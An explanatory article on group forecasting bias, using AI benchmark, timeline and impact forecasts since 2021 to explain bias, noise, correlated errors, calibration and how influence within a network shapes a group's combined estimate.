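# Group forecasting bias in AI capability and timeline estimates

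## What group bias is and how it differs from noise

Group forecasting bias is the signed error in a group's combined estimate that remains however many members the group adds. The idea comes from the study of collective judgement. In the field's founding example, from 1907, Francis Galton found that the median of fairgoers' guesses at the weight of an ox was within 0.8 per cent of the true weight. The guesses scattered widely on both sides of the true weight, so the errors cancelled. When most members of a group err in the same direction, little of the error cancels, and adding members barely changes the combined estimate.

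Group bias matters in practice for AI because most published dates for when AI will reach some ability come from surveys of researchers, forecasting teams or prediction platforms. Groups of evaluators also make many of the judgements that a system is safe. Checking such estimates against outcomes is slow, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) counts the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The number of people who took part and how closely they agreed don't show whether an estimate is biased, though it is tempting to rely on them in the meantime.

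### What groups estimate, and which way an error points

In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a typical expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists answer regular rounds of questions, as do superforecasters, people with top accuracy records in earlier forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports several kinds of estimate from one round in spring 2026. On a benchmark (a standard test of ability), the median expert expected the best AI system of 2026 to succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The median expert also gave an 80 per cent probability that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If AGI does come, the median expert expected it in 2050.

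Groups also estimate how safe a system is, often by reviewing a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Reviewers' confidence in its conclusion can be too high or too low, like any other forecast.

| Kind of estimate | Understates | Overstates |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Forecast below the score AI reached | Forecast above it |
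| Date of a milestone | Forecast later than the true date | Forecast earlier than the true date |
| Probability of a milestone by a deadline | Lower than the share of such milestones that arrive in time | Higher than that share |
| Confidence that a system is safe | Lower than the share of comparable systems that prove safe | Higher than that share |

The top three rows concern progress and the last concerns safety. The direction of bias is easiest to get backwards for dates, because a later date means slower progress. A group that forecasts 2050 for something that arrives in 2035 has understated progress by 15 years. Judging bias in probabilities requires a set of questions, because if a group gives 10 per cent to a single event and it happens, the group may have been biased or just unlucky.

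Identifying group bias requires a question that defines what would count as the event, which is difficult for AGI. The panel's definition required a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in it, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Other definitions differ, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that three of the most cited recent ones measure three different quantities. The choice of definition can change forecast dates greatly. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap is not evidence of bias, because the two questions have different true answers.

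### Bias, noise and shared error

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, separate bias from noise with a coin game. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters estimate the probability of two heads. The correct answer is 0.25. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time answers 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 in every round. This error is bias, because anyone who knew of the mistaken belief could predict its direction and size. Another forecaster hears the result of an unrelated toss, mistakes it for the first toss of the pair, and answers 0 after tails and 0.5 after heads. These answers are noisy, because they average 0.25 over many rounds but vary for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

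If a hundred people share the mistaken belief, their average answer is 0.36. If each person instead hears a different unrelated toss, their errors cancel and the average is close to the correct answer, 0.25. But if they all hear the same unrelated toss, they all answer 0 or all answer 0.5, and their average is as wrong as any one answer. This shared error looks like bias within any one round, but like noise across many rounds.

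In symbols, let T be the truth, xᵢ the estimate of member i, and x̄ the average of N such estimates. Each member's error has three parts:

xᵢ − T = b + s + nᵢ

Here b is the bias that recurs on every question of the type, s is an error that all members make on this question but that averages zero across questions, and nᵢ is the member's private noise. Averaging over members shrinks only the noise, so b + s remains in the group's error on any one question. No one can tell from that question alone how much of this remaining error would recur on the next.

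An identity ties the group's error to the errors of its members without any assumption about where they come from. Scott Page's diversity prediction theorem states that the squared error of the mean equals the average squared individual error minus the variance of the estimates:

(x̄ − T)² = average of (xᵢ − T)² − average of (xᵢ − x̄)²

The proof takes two lines.

1. Write xᵢ − T = (xᵢ − x̄) + (x̄ − T), square both sides and average over the members.
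2. The cross term is zero because deviations from a mean sum to zero, so the average of (xᵢ − T)² equals the average of (xᵢ − x̄)² plus (x̄ − T)², and rearranging gives the theorem.

In machine learning, the same result is called the ambiguity decomposition, which *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) traces to Krogh and Vedelsby in 1995. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) describes it as equivalent to the definition of sample variance.

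Suppose three people forecast a benchmark score of 30, 51 and 54 per cent, and the true score is 60. Their mean is 45, with a squared error of 225. The individual squared errors are 900, 81 and 36, which average 339. The variance of the forecasts is 114, and 339 − 114 = 225, the squared error of the mean. Two of the three forecasters beat the group, which is consistent with the theorem. As *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses, the theorem implies only that the mean does no worse than the average member.

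More varied estimates do not necessarily bring a smaller error, though advocates of diverse groups have sometimes read the theorem's minus sign that way. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) gives a case in which diversity rises from 0.04 to 0.14 and the squared error grows more than fortyfold. Adding a wild guess raises the average individual error as well as the diversity. Convergence can also reduce individual error without improving the group's estimate. If the three forecasters talk and all settle on 45, their average squared error falls from 339 to 225, but the group's estimate does not change. Mahjabin and Baten (2025), in *The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks*, draw from the theorem the rule that discussion improves the group's answer only when it cuts individual error by more than it cuts diversity.

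### How many independent people a group is worth

The theorem applies to one set of estimates after the fact. To know what to expect from a larger group, one needs the correlation between members' errors. Suppose every member's error has variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

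σ²/N + ((N − 1)/N)ρσ²

When forecasters' errors are independent, ρ is zero and the variance of their average is σ²/N. If σ is 10 percentage points on a benchmark forecast and N is 100, that variance is 100/100 = 1, so the average would typically miss by about one point. If ρ is 0.3 instead, the variance is 1 + 0.99 × 0.3 × 100 = 30.7, and the average would typically miss by about five and a half points.

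Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. For N sources with equal correlation ρ, that number is N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ). Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) use the same formula for teams of language models in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*. The hundred forecasters are equivalent to 100/30.7, or about three, independent ones. Adding more forecasters barely helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, here 3.3. Ten forecasters reduce the variance from 100 to 37, a hundred reduce it to 30.7, and a thousand reduce it to 30.07.

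The correlation of 0.3 is an illustration, but correlated errors are easy to find in practice. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) finds significant correlation among the errors of professional economists in the Philadelphia Fed's quarterly survey. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 among language models' errors, which means three models provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

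A common bias is more stubborn still. If every member also leans by b, the average leans by b, since averaging a constant returns the constant. The expected squared error of the group is then

b² + σ²/N + ((N − 1)/N)ρσ²

and N does not appear in the first term. Let the forecasters above understate every score by 8 points, so that b² = 64. A hundred of them have an expected squared error of 94.7 and a thousand have 94.07. Even with perfectly independent noise, a hundred would be left with 65, of which 64 is bias.

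### Scoring probabilities

The Brier score, which Glenn W. Brier proposed in 1950, is the usual measure of accuracy for probability estimates. For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while one who says 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

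Calibration is a property of many forecasts together. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, of 100 events given an 80 per cent chance, about 80 occur. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency every time can be well calibrated but nearly useless, so forecasters also need information that distinguishes one case from another.

Satopää and colleagues used Brier scores to estimate how much each source of error matters. Their data came from the Good Judgment Project, which entered thousands of volunteers in geopolitical forecasting tournaments run for the US intelligence community. The project named the top 2 per cent each year superforecasters. Eliminating noise would have cut a typical comparison group's Brier score by about half, while eliminating bias or supplying the missing information would each have cut it by about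 a quarter. These shares are for individual forecasters, and if averaging their forecasts removed all the noise, bias would account for roughly half of the remaining error.

Simple averaging removes nearly all of its error by reducing noise. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, averaged the probabilities of untrained forecasters from the same tournaments. Lower noise improved the Brier score by 0.07, but more bias and lost information worsened it by 0.02. The added bias pulled the average towards 0.5. Probabilities cannot go above 1 or below 0, so noise mostly lowers high ones and raises low ones, and this shift remains in the average. Crowds of 75 did slightly better than crowds of 5, again mostly because of lower noise, but still had the bias.

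In the 2021 analysis, too, bias was harder to reduce than noise. One reason the analysis suggests is that correcting a bias may require a base rate. To find one, a forecaster must first choose a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough that their frequencies can serve as a starting estimate. For the chance of a new arms embargo, the base rate might be how often the United Nations Security Council has imposed one.

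A good overall record does not rule out a bias on AI. For example, a group might answer 100 questions on AI and 100 on climate technology, each asking whether some advance will happen by a deadline, and give every one a probability of 30 per cent. If 45 of the AI advances and 15 of the climate advances happen, the total is 60 of 200, or exactly 30 per cent, so the group is perfectly calibrated overall. But it has understated AI progress by 15 percentage points and overstated climate progress by the same amount. The overall Brier score does not reveal this either, because it is 0.21, the same as if 30 of the 100 advances had happened in each field. The bias shows up only when the AI questions are counted separately. Their Brier score is 0.27, worse than the 0.25 the group would have got by answering 50 per cent every time.

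Something like this happened in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute reports that participants underestimated AI benchmark results and overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, but the actual cost was $7.50.

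Accuracy can also differ between fields. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, examined an AI tournament on the public forecasting platform Metaculus and found an average log score of 0.701 (higher is better), compared with 2.17 for all resolved questions with numerical answers on the platform. AI questions may be harder, and a low score does not show that forecasts lean in one direction. Metaculus's own analysis, *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, found that its AI forecasts comfortably beat naive baselines. The lean in the tournament differed between questions about benchmarks and those about measures such as computing power, so a single figure for AI can hide errors that offset each other.

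### Why agreement is weak evidence

The spread of opinion within a group reflects only the members' private noise, because bias and shared error shift everyone's forecasts together. In the example with σ = 10 and ρ = 0.3, members' forecasts would typically lie about 8.4 points from the group mean. A reader who assumed independence would divide that by the square root of 100 and conclude that the average was good to within 0.84 points, when its typical error is 5.5 points before any common bias. If the correlation rises to 0.9, the forecasts typically lie about 3.2 points from their mean, but the typical error of that mean grows to 9.5 points.

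*Experts' earning forecasts* finds that stock analysts disagreed about company earnings by an amount 3 to 10 times smaller than the error in their forecasts. People who rely on advisers seem not to allow for errors that advisers share. In three experiments in *Aggregation of Opinions Based on Correlated Cues and Advisors*, Budescu and Yu (2007) varied how strongly the advisers' evidence was correlated. Participants were more confident when the advisers agreed more, but their confidence did not respond to the correlation.

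Agreement is still informative when errors are close to independent, since a narrow spread then indicates a precise average. In *Belief Dependence*, the philosopher Zach Barnett tests whether agreement is informative by asking whether, before hearing these people's answers, one should have expected them to agree. If their agreement was certain in advance, twenty opinions count for no more than one. Twenty AI researchers who extrapolate the same published trend will name similar dates whether or not the trend holds, so their answers add little information beyond the trend.

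## Which way forecasts of AI progress have missed

Panels that forecast AI benchmark scores have mostly guessed too low. Forecasts of AI's effects on jobs, products and laboratory work have erred in both directions, and some of the best known were far too high. The scored forecasts come from a few tournaments and surveys since 2021, plus individuals' claims with dates attached, and many of the questions are about the same few tests.

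### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and other threats, and tried to persuade one another. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 of these questions had resolved by mid-2025.

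On AI, participants forecast the best scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (reading comprehension of long passages). They also forecast when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The probabilities that participants had given to what happened appear in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*:

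| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each figure is the chance the group gave to a result at least as good as the actual one, a calibrated group's figures would spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent over many questions and average 50, not 100. Every figure in the table is below 50, though the experts' 43.5 per cent for QuALITY is close enough to 50 that it could be a fair forecast.

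The tournament's climate forecasts erred the other way, overestimating progress. Superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated the 2024 cost of renewable hydrogen, which was $7.50 a kilogram, and the experts were further off at $3.50. Plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The superforecasters answered in both fields, so general caution about new technology cannot explain their low AI forecasts.

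Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual participants did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The evidence that the median beat the no-change rule was weak, and there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

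Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions did not correlate significantly with their views on long-run risks, including the risk from AI. The superforecasters' larger misses on benchmarks therefore do not show that the experts are right about the longer term. A question that resolves in 2030 could provide some evidence. Superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9 per cent.

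### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2026

Forecasters in an earlier contest had already underestimated progress on MATH by a wide margin. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher whose group had created the test, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The best MATH score was then 6.9 per cent. Hypermind's forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by 30 June 2022, and the actual figure was 50.3. On MMLU they expected 57 per cent and the best system reached 68. Both results lay in the far tails of their forecasts. Systems also improved somewhat faster than they expected at recognising actions in video, but somewhat more slowly at classifying images altered to fool a system.

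The size and direction of the MATH miss depended on the deadline. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) notes that the 50.3 per cent result came out on the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7 per cent, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7 per cent would have been too high.

Forecasts for the following June were better. The best MATH score rose to 69.6 per cent, slightly below the middle of Steinhardt's forecast range, and the best MMLU score was somewhat above the middle of his range for that benchmark. The Metaculus crowd was about as accurate. Hypermind's forecasters again greatly underestimated the MMLU score. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, then the 2022 tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and finally Hypermind. The tournament had no questions about 2023, so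 Steinhardt judged its participants against Metaculus's later forecasts for 2024 instead of actual results.

By 2025 one group of forecasters was close on several benchmarks. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and received answers from 421 people. Most of them came through its newsletter and posts on X, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, published the results with the survey's organisers:

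| Question for the end of 2025 | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
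| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open (*How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 2025). The model raised the FrontierMath record from 2 to 24 per cent and the SWE-bench record from 55 to 71.7 per cent, so people who answered after the announcement had much less to predict.

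The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Some respondents argued that the test was hard but did not extrapolate from the recent trend in scores. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking ability. The revenue forecast started from an outdated figure; the three companies' combined revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Even tripling the correct figure would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion, which was still too low because revenue grew nearly fivefold.

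The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel made two more low forecasts soon afterwards. In its survey of November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best system to solve 14 per cent of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent shortly after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader of that post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model solved five where the median forecast for 2026 was about two.

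The second forecast was of the length of task that AI can complete with 80 per cent success. When the spring 2026 survey wave opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. This exceeded the public's forecast, and the increase from 1.5 hours was more than four-fifths of what experts had expected by the end of the year.

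The broadest review of past forecasts is by Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with events up to October. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever the leaders promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen months.

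Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the prize problems. Todd had also been too cautious, giving such a result a 7 per cent chance by December 2027.

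Todd had also forecast 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel, and AI reached 94 per cent by September. The forecast and the result may not refer to quite the same questions, because in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42 per cent of the problems, according to its page for *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Corrections on that scale could change a score by many points, but AI had already scored 40 per cent at the end of 2025, above Todd's forecast and before the revision.

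Todd attributes the errors partly to doubt that the faster progress since 2024 would last. Many of Todd's own forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Todd also misread low scores. When a benchmark score is low, steady progress tends to multiply it, so a rise from 2 to 4 per cent resembles one from 10 to 20, not 10 to 12.

### Forecasts that were too high

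Overestimates of AI progress have a longer history. According to Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*, the researchers who coined the term "artificial intelligence" told a funder to expect "a significant advance" in machine language use, self-improvement and creativity from a two-month, ten-person study in 1956.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, included enough numerical predictions to be graded. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, at which a year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months. In July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75 per cent. The scenario predicted a best SWE-bench score of 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5 per cent. It also predicted that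 a company would reach a $500 billion valuation four months earlier than one did. But its revenue forecasts were too low. Todd notes that the scenario's largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

Company leaders have predicted several advances too early. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would write 90 per cent of code within six months. By the end of the year that was true inside Anthropic, but the share at other software companies was 25 to 40 per cent, according to HNGN's *Anthropic CEO warns AI could make software engineers obsolete within 12 months* (2026). Early in 2025 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta predicted that AI would probably work as a mid-level engineer that year. By April he predicted that AI would write most of the code for Meta's AI agent projects in another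 12 to 18 months, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg 'predicts' AI will write most of Meta's code* (2025).

In April 2025, Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, expected AI "employees" with their own company accounts to start working in large firms within a year. A year later, Futurism's *Today Is the Day Anthropic Promised* (2026) called this forecast dead wrong. It cited security failures and doubts about reliability but gave no count of firms using such agents, so it is unclear how far off the forecast was.

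The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts only one of five settled predictions by prominent forecasters as correct, a harsher verdict than Todd's. It deliberately logs the loudest claims, so its hit rate is weak evidence about forecasts in general. Amodei's forecast suggests how both verdicts can be partly right. Company leaders may see accurately what their own engineers are doing, then assume other firms will follow within months.

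The best-known wrong forecast about jobs is from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who predicted in 2016 that computers would replace radiologists within five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (2026) reports that the number of radiologists is instead on course to grow by roughly 26 per cent over the coming decades. In an interview it quotes, Hinton says he was wrong because faster and cheaper reading of scans led hospitals to perform more of them, and because he had modelled the whole profession on one former student who did nothing but read scans. Regulators have since approved about a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans, so his forecast was much more accurate about what software would learn to do than about employment.

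Many forecasts that look too high come true later than predicted. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its one-year predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It finds that the misses were more often wrong about timing than about direction. In 2023, for example, it predicted that within a year someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model, which happened only later. The report grades itself, but it publishes a reason for each verdict.

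### Opposite errors in biology

Two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute show forecasters erring in opposite directions on closely related questions. The first, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters in 2025 on when AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting. Most said after 2030, but the study reports that OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025, within months of the survey. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8 per cent on the whole test, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities.

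The experts' median estimate for the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched the top team. Most experts had not expected AI to reach that level until the 2030s, so they had also expected the fivefold increase in risk to come that late.

In the second study, forecasters overestimated how much language models would help novices in the laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks relevant to reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or the internet plus language models. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group would complete all three tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill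 Uplift*). The median forecasts were 12 per cent without language models and 27 per cent with them. The actual shares were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent.

Those percentages amount to about five people in one group and four in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. But 27 per cent would have meant about 20 successes in the group with language models, and chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a shortfall. Superforecasters came closest, with a median of 16 per cent for that group, and virologists were furthest off at 40 per cent. On the tournament's benchmarks, superforecasters had been further from the truth than the experts. One explanation for both results is that superforecasters expect less change, so they are more accurate than the experts only when little happens.

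### Whether groups understate AI progress

The number of low forecasts makes the case for a general bias look stronger than it is, because many of the outcomes share a cause. If the tournament's four AI outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 on the experts'. But improvements in language models contributed to all four. If a single advance could have produced all four, the chance of them all happening could have been as high as the smallest individual probability, which was 2.3 per cent for superforecasters and 8.6 per cent for experts. On that assumption, the superforecasters' low forecasts are still surprising, but the experts' could be bad luck.

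The studies also overlap in what they cover. MATH appears in both the Steinhardt contest and the tournament, FrontierMath in both the 2025 survey and Todd's scorecard, and AI revenue in several places. The large benchmark misses fall into perhaps three bursts of progress: language models in 2022 and 2023, reasoning models from late 2024, and research mathematics in 2026. If forecasts for each burst were independent and equally likely to miss in either direction, all three would underestimate progress one time in eight. This suggests a bias, but the evidence is far weaker than a count of the individual questions would imply.

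Average errors on new benchmarks will also tend toward underestimation, because a record score can never fall. When Hypermind's forecasters predicted 12.7 per cent on MATH, the record was 6.9 per cent, so they could have been at most 5.8 points too high but up to 87.3 points too low. This asymmetry does not explain why so many forecasts were too low, however, since an unbiased median should be too low only about half the time.

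Scoring forecasts before their deadlines creates a subtler bias, because underestimates of progress can be identified sooner than overestimates. If a panel places an event after 2030, the forecast can already have proved too late, but no one can yet show that it was too early. The virology threshold and the 2054 date for a famous mathematical problem could therefore only have been counted as underestimates. Similarly, a record score can pass a year-end forecast in May, but no one can show that a forecast was too high until December. A fair count should wait until all of a survey's deadlines have passed and include every question. The 2025 survey meets that standard. On its five benchmarks, the median forecast was clearly too low twice, clearly too high once and about right twice.

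The choice of questions also matters. Forecasting questions need outcomes that someone can check, and developers can train AI systems on tasks with checkable answers. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten predictions that the forecaster Ajeya Cotra made that January. By August, AI was well ahead of them in mathematics and a bit ahead in games, but only roughly on schedule in making videos and organising events. For example, no AI had planned a wedding from start to finish. Cotra puts the overall pace at 30 to 50 per cent faster than predicted, but concedes that easily specified milestones are disproportionately easy for AI. But question-writers did not always pick tests on which AI was already improving. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because it was so far beyond the systems of the day.

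The case that forecasters tend to underestimate AI progress is strongest for benchmarks during periods when progress sped up. It does not extend to everything AI affects. Hanania's *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* separates the prediction that AI will improve very fast, which has proved right, from the prediction that it will transform the world, which has not come true so far. Todd's scorecard is consistent with this, since most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now.

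Some forecasts of AI's effects have also been too low. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI revenue, which measures real-world use, and most expected AI to assist with 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was 5.7 per cent. Many of the forecasts that were too high came from individual executives, who have different information and incentives from survey panels, so differences between the two groups' errors may reflect who made the forecasts rather than what they were forecasting. Comparing forecasts from the same group reduces this problem. Respondents to the 2025 survey put revenue at about half its true level and public concern at about three times its true level.

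Both sides of this record bear on the panel's dates for AGI. The panel's definition requires a system that outperforms professionals across non-physical work, which resembles a very broad benchmark, but the system must also be on sale at a limited cost. Past benchmark misses are a reason to suspect that the dates are too late, but a weaker one than if AGI were only a test score.

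## How the structure of communication moves a group's estimate

Communication can change a group's combined estimate without any new evidence, because some members gain more influence than others. If all members keep equal influence, their average stays the same even if they talk until they agree. If a few members dominate, the average shifts towards their estimates, and whether this makes it more accurate depends on the true value. Researchers call this concentration "influence centralisation". In the review *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, Centola (2022) treats it as the key network property affecting a crowd's accuracy.

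### The DeGroot model

The standard model of the process comes from the statistician Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974. Each member starts with an estimate, looks at other members' estimates, and takes a weighted average of them and their own. Everyone then repeats the step with the revised numbers. If Tᵢⱼ is the weight that member i gives to member j, and each member's weights sum to 1, then member i's estimate in round t is

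pᵢ(t) = Tᵢ₁p₁(t − 1) + Tᵢ₂p₂(t − 1) + … + Tᵢₙpₙ(t − 1)

Under two conditions, all members converge on the same number. Every member's view must be able to reach every other member, if only through intermediaries, and the group must not fall into a cycle, as two people would if each kept adopting the other's last answer. The number they converge on is a weighted average of the first estimates:

consensus = s₁p₁(0) + s₂p₂(0) + … + sₙpₙ(0)

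Here sᵢ is the influence of member i, and the influences sum to 1. A member's influence is each person's influence multiplied by the weight that person gives the member, summed over the whole group. Members are therefore more influential when other influential members trust them.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla forecast a benchmark score of 30, 40 and 70 per cent, and each then repeatedly revises their forecast to a weighted average of the group's current forecasts. Ana and Ben each give a weight of 0.5 to their own forecast and 0.5 to Carla's. Carla gives 0.8 to her own and 0.1 to each of the others. After one round their forecasts are 50, 55 and 63, and after two they are 56.5, 59 and 60.9. They converge on 60, compared with a simple average of 46.7 for the initial forecasts. Carla's initial forecast has a weight of 5/7 in the final one and the others have 1/7 each, which gives (30 + 40 + 5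 × 70)/7 = 60.

Carla dominates partly because the others listen to her and partly because she hardly listens to them. Stubbornness alone is enough to give someone influence, since the others keep adjusting toward an estimate that doesn't change.

If all three had equal influence, they would converge on 46.7, and the group's error would be the same as before they spoke. Communication therefore doesn't change a group's bias when its members have equal influence.

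### Why the largest influence must vanish

A large group's estimate is accurate only if its members' private errors cancel, and a dominant member's error does not cancel. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2010) gave an exact condition for groups that follow DeGroot's rule and whose members' first estimates are independent and correct on average. As such a group grows, its consensus converges on the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks to zero.

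If the errors in members' first estimates are independent and each has variance σ², the variance of the consensus is σ² multiplied by the sum of the squared influences. When N members have equal influence, that sum is 1/N, so it approaches zero as the group grows. If one member keeps a third of the influence, the sum can't fall below 1/9, so the consensus can't be more accurate than the average of nine independent estimates, however large the group is.

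In a star-shaped network, where everyone talks only to one central person, that person's influence on the group's estimate does not shrink to zero as the group grows. Suppose all members weight their contacts equally and count themselves as one of them. In a star of n people, the central person then fills n of the 3n − 2 places on everyone's lists of contacts and has influence in proportion. That share is 34 per cent in a group of 40 and still a third in a group of a million. Golub and Jackson show that, where ties run both ways, a group avoids this problem exactly when the best-connected member's share of all ties shrinks to zero as the group grows.

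A small clique can have the same effect as a single centre. If everyone gives at least some fixed weight to the same few people, even through intermediaries, those people's errors never average out. How quickly a group reaches consensus is unrelated to whether that consensus is accurate.

Golub and Jackson's condition concerns only noise. If all members share a bias, any weighted average of their estimates has that same bias, including the simple average. Communication of this kind can change a group's bias only when members have different biases and unequal influence.

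Tian, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility optimization for wisdom of crowds*, calculate which distribution of influence would minimise a group's bias. They use a version of DeGroot's model in which members can stay partly attached to their first estimates. When everyone errs in the same direction, bias is lowest if the least biased members have all the influence. When members err in opposite directions, the right weights can make their errors cancel. Both solutions require knowing each member's bias, for example from earlier questions with known answers. Concentrating influence also leaves fewer people to average out noise, so the arrangement with the least bias may not have the smallest total error.

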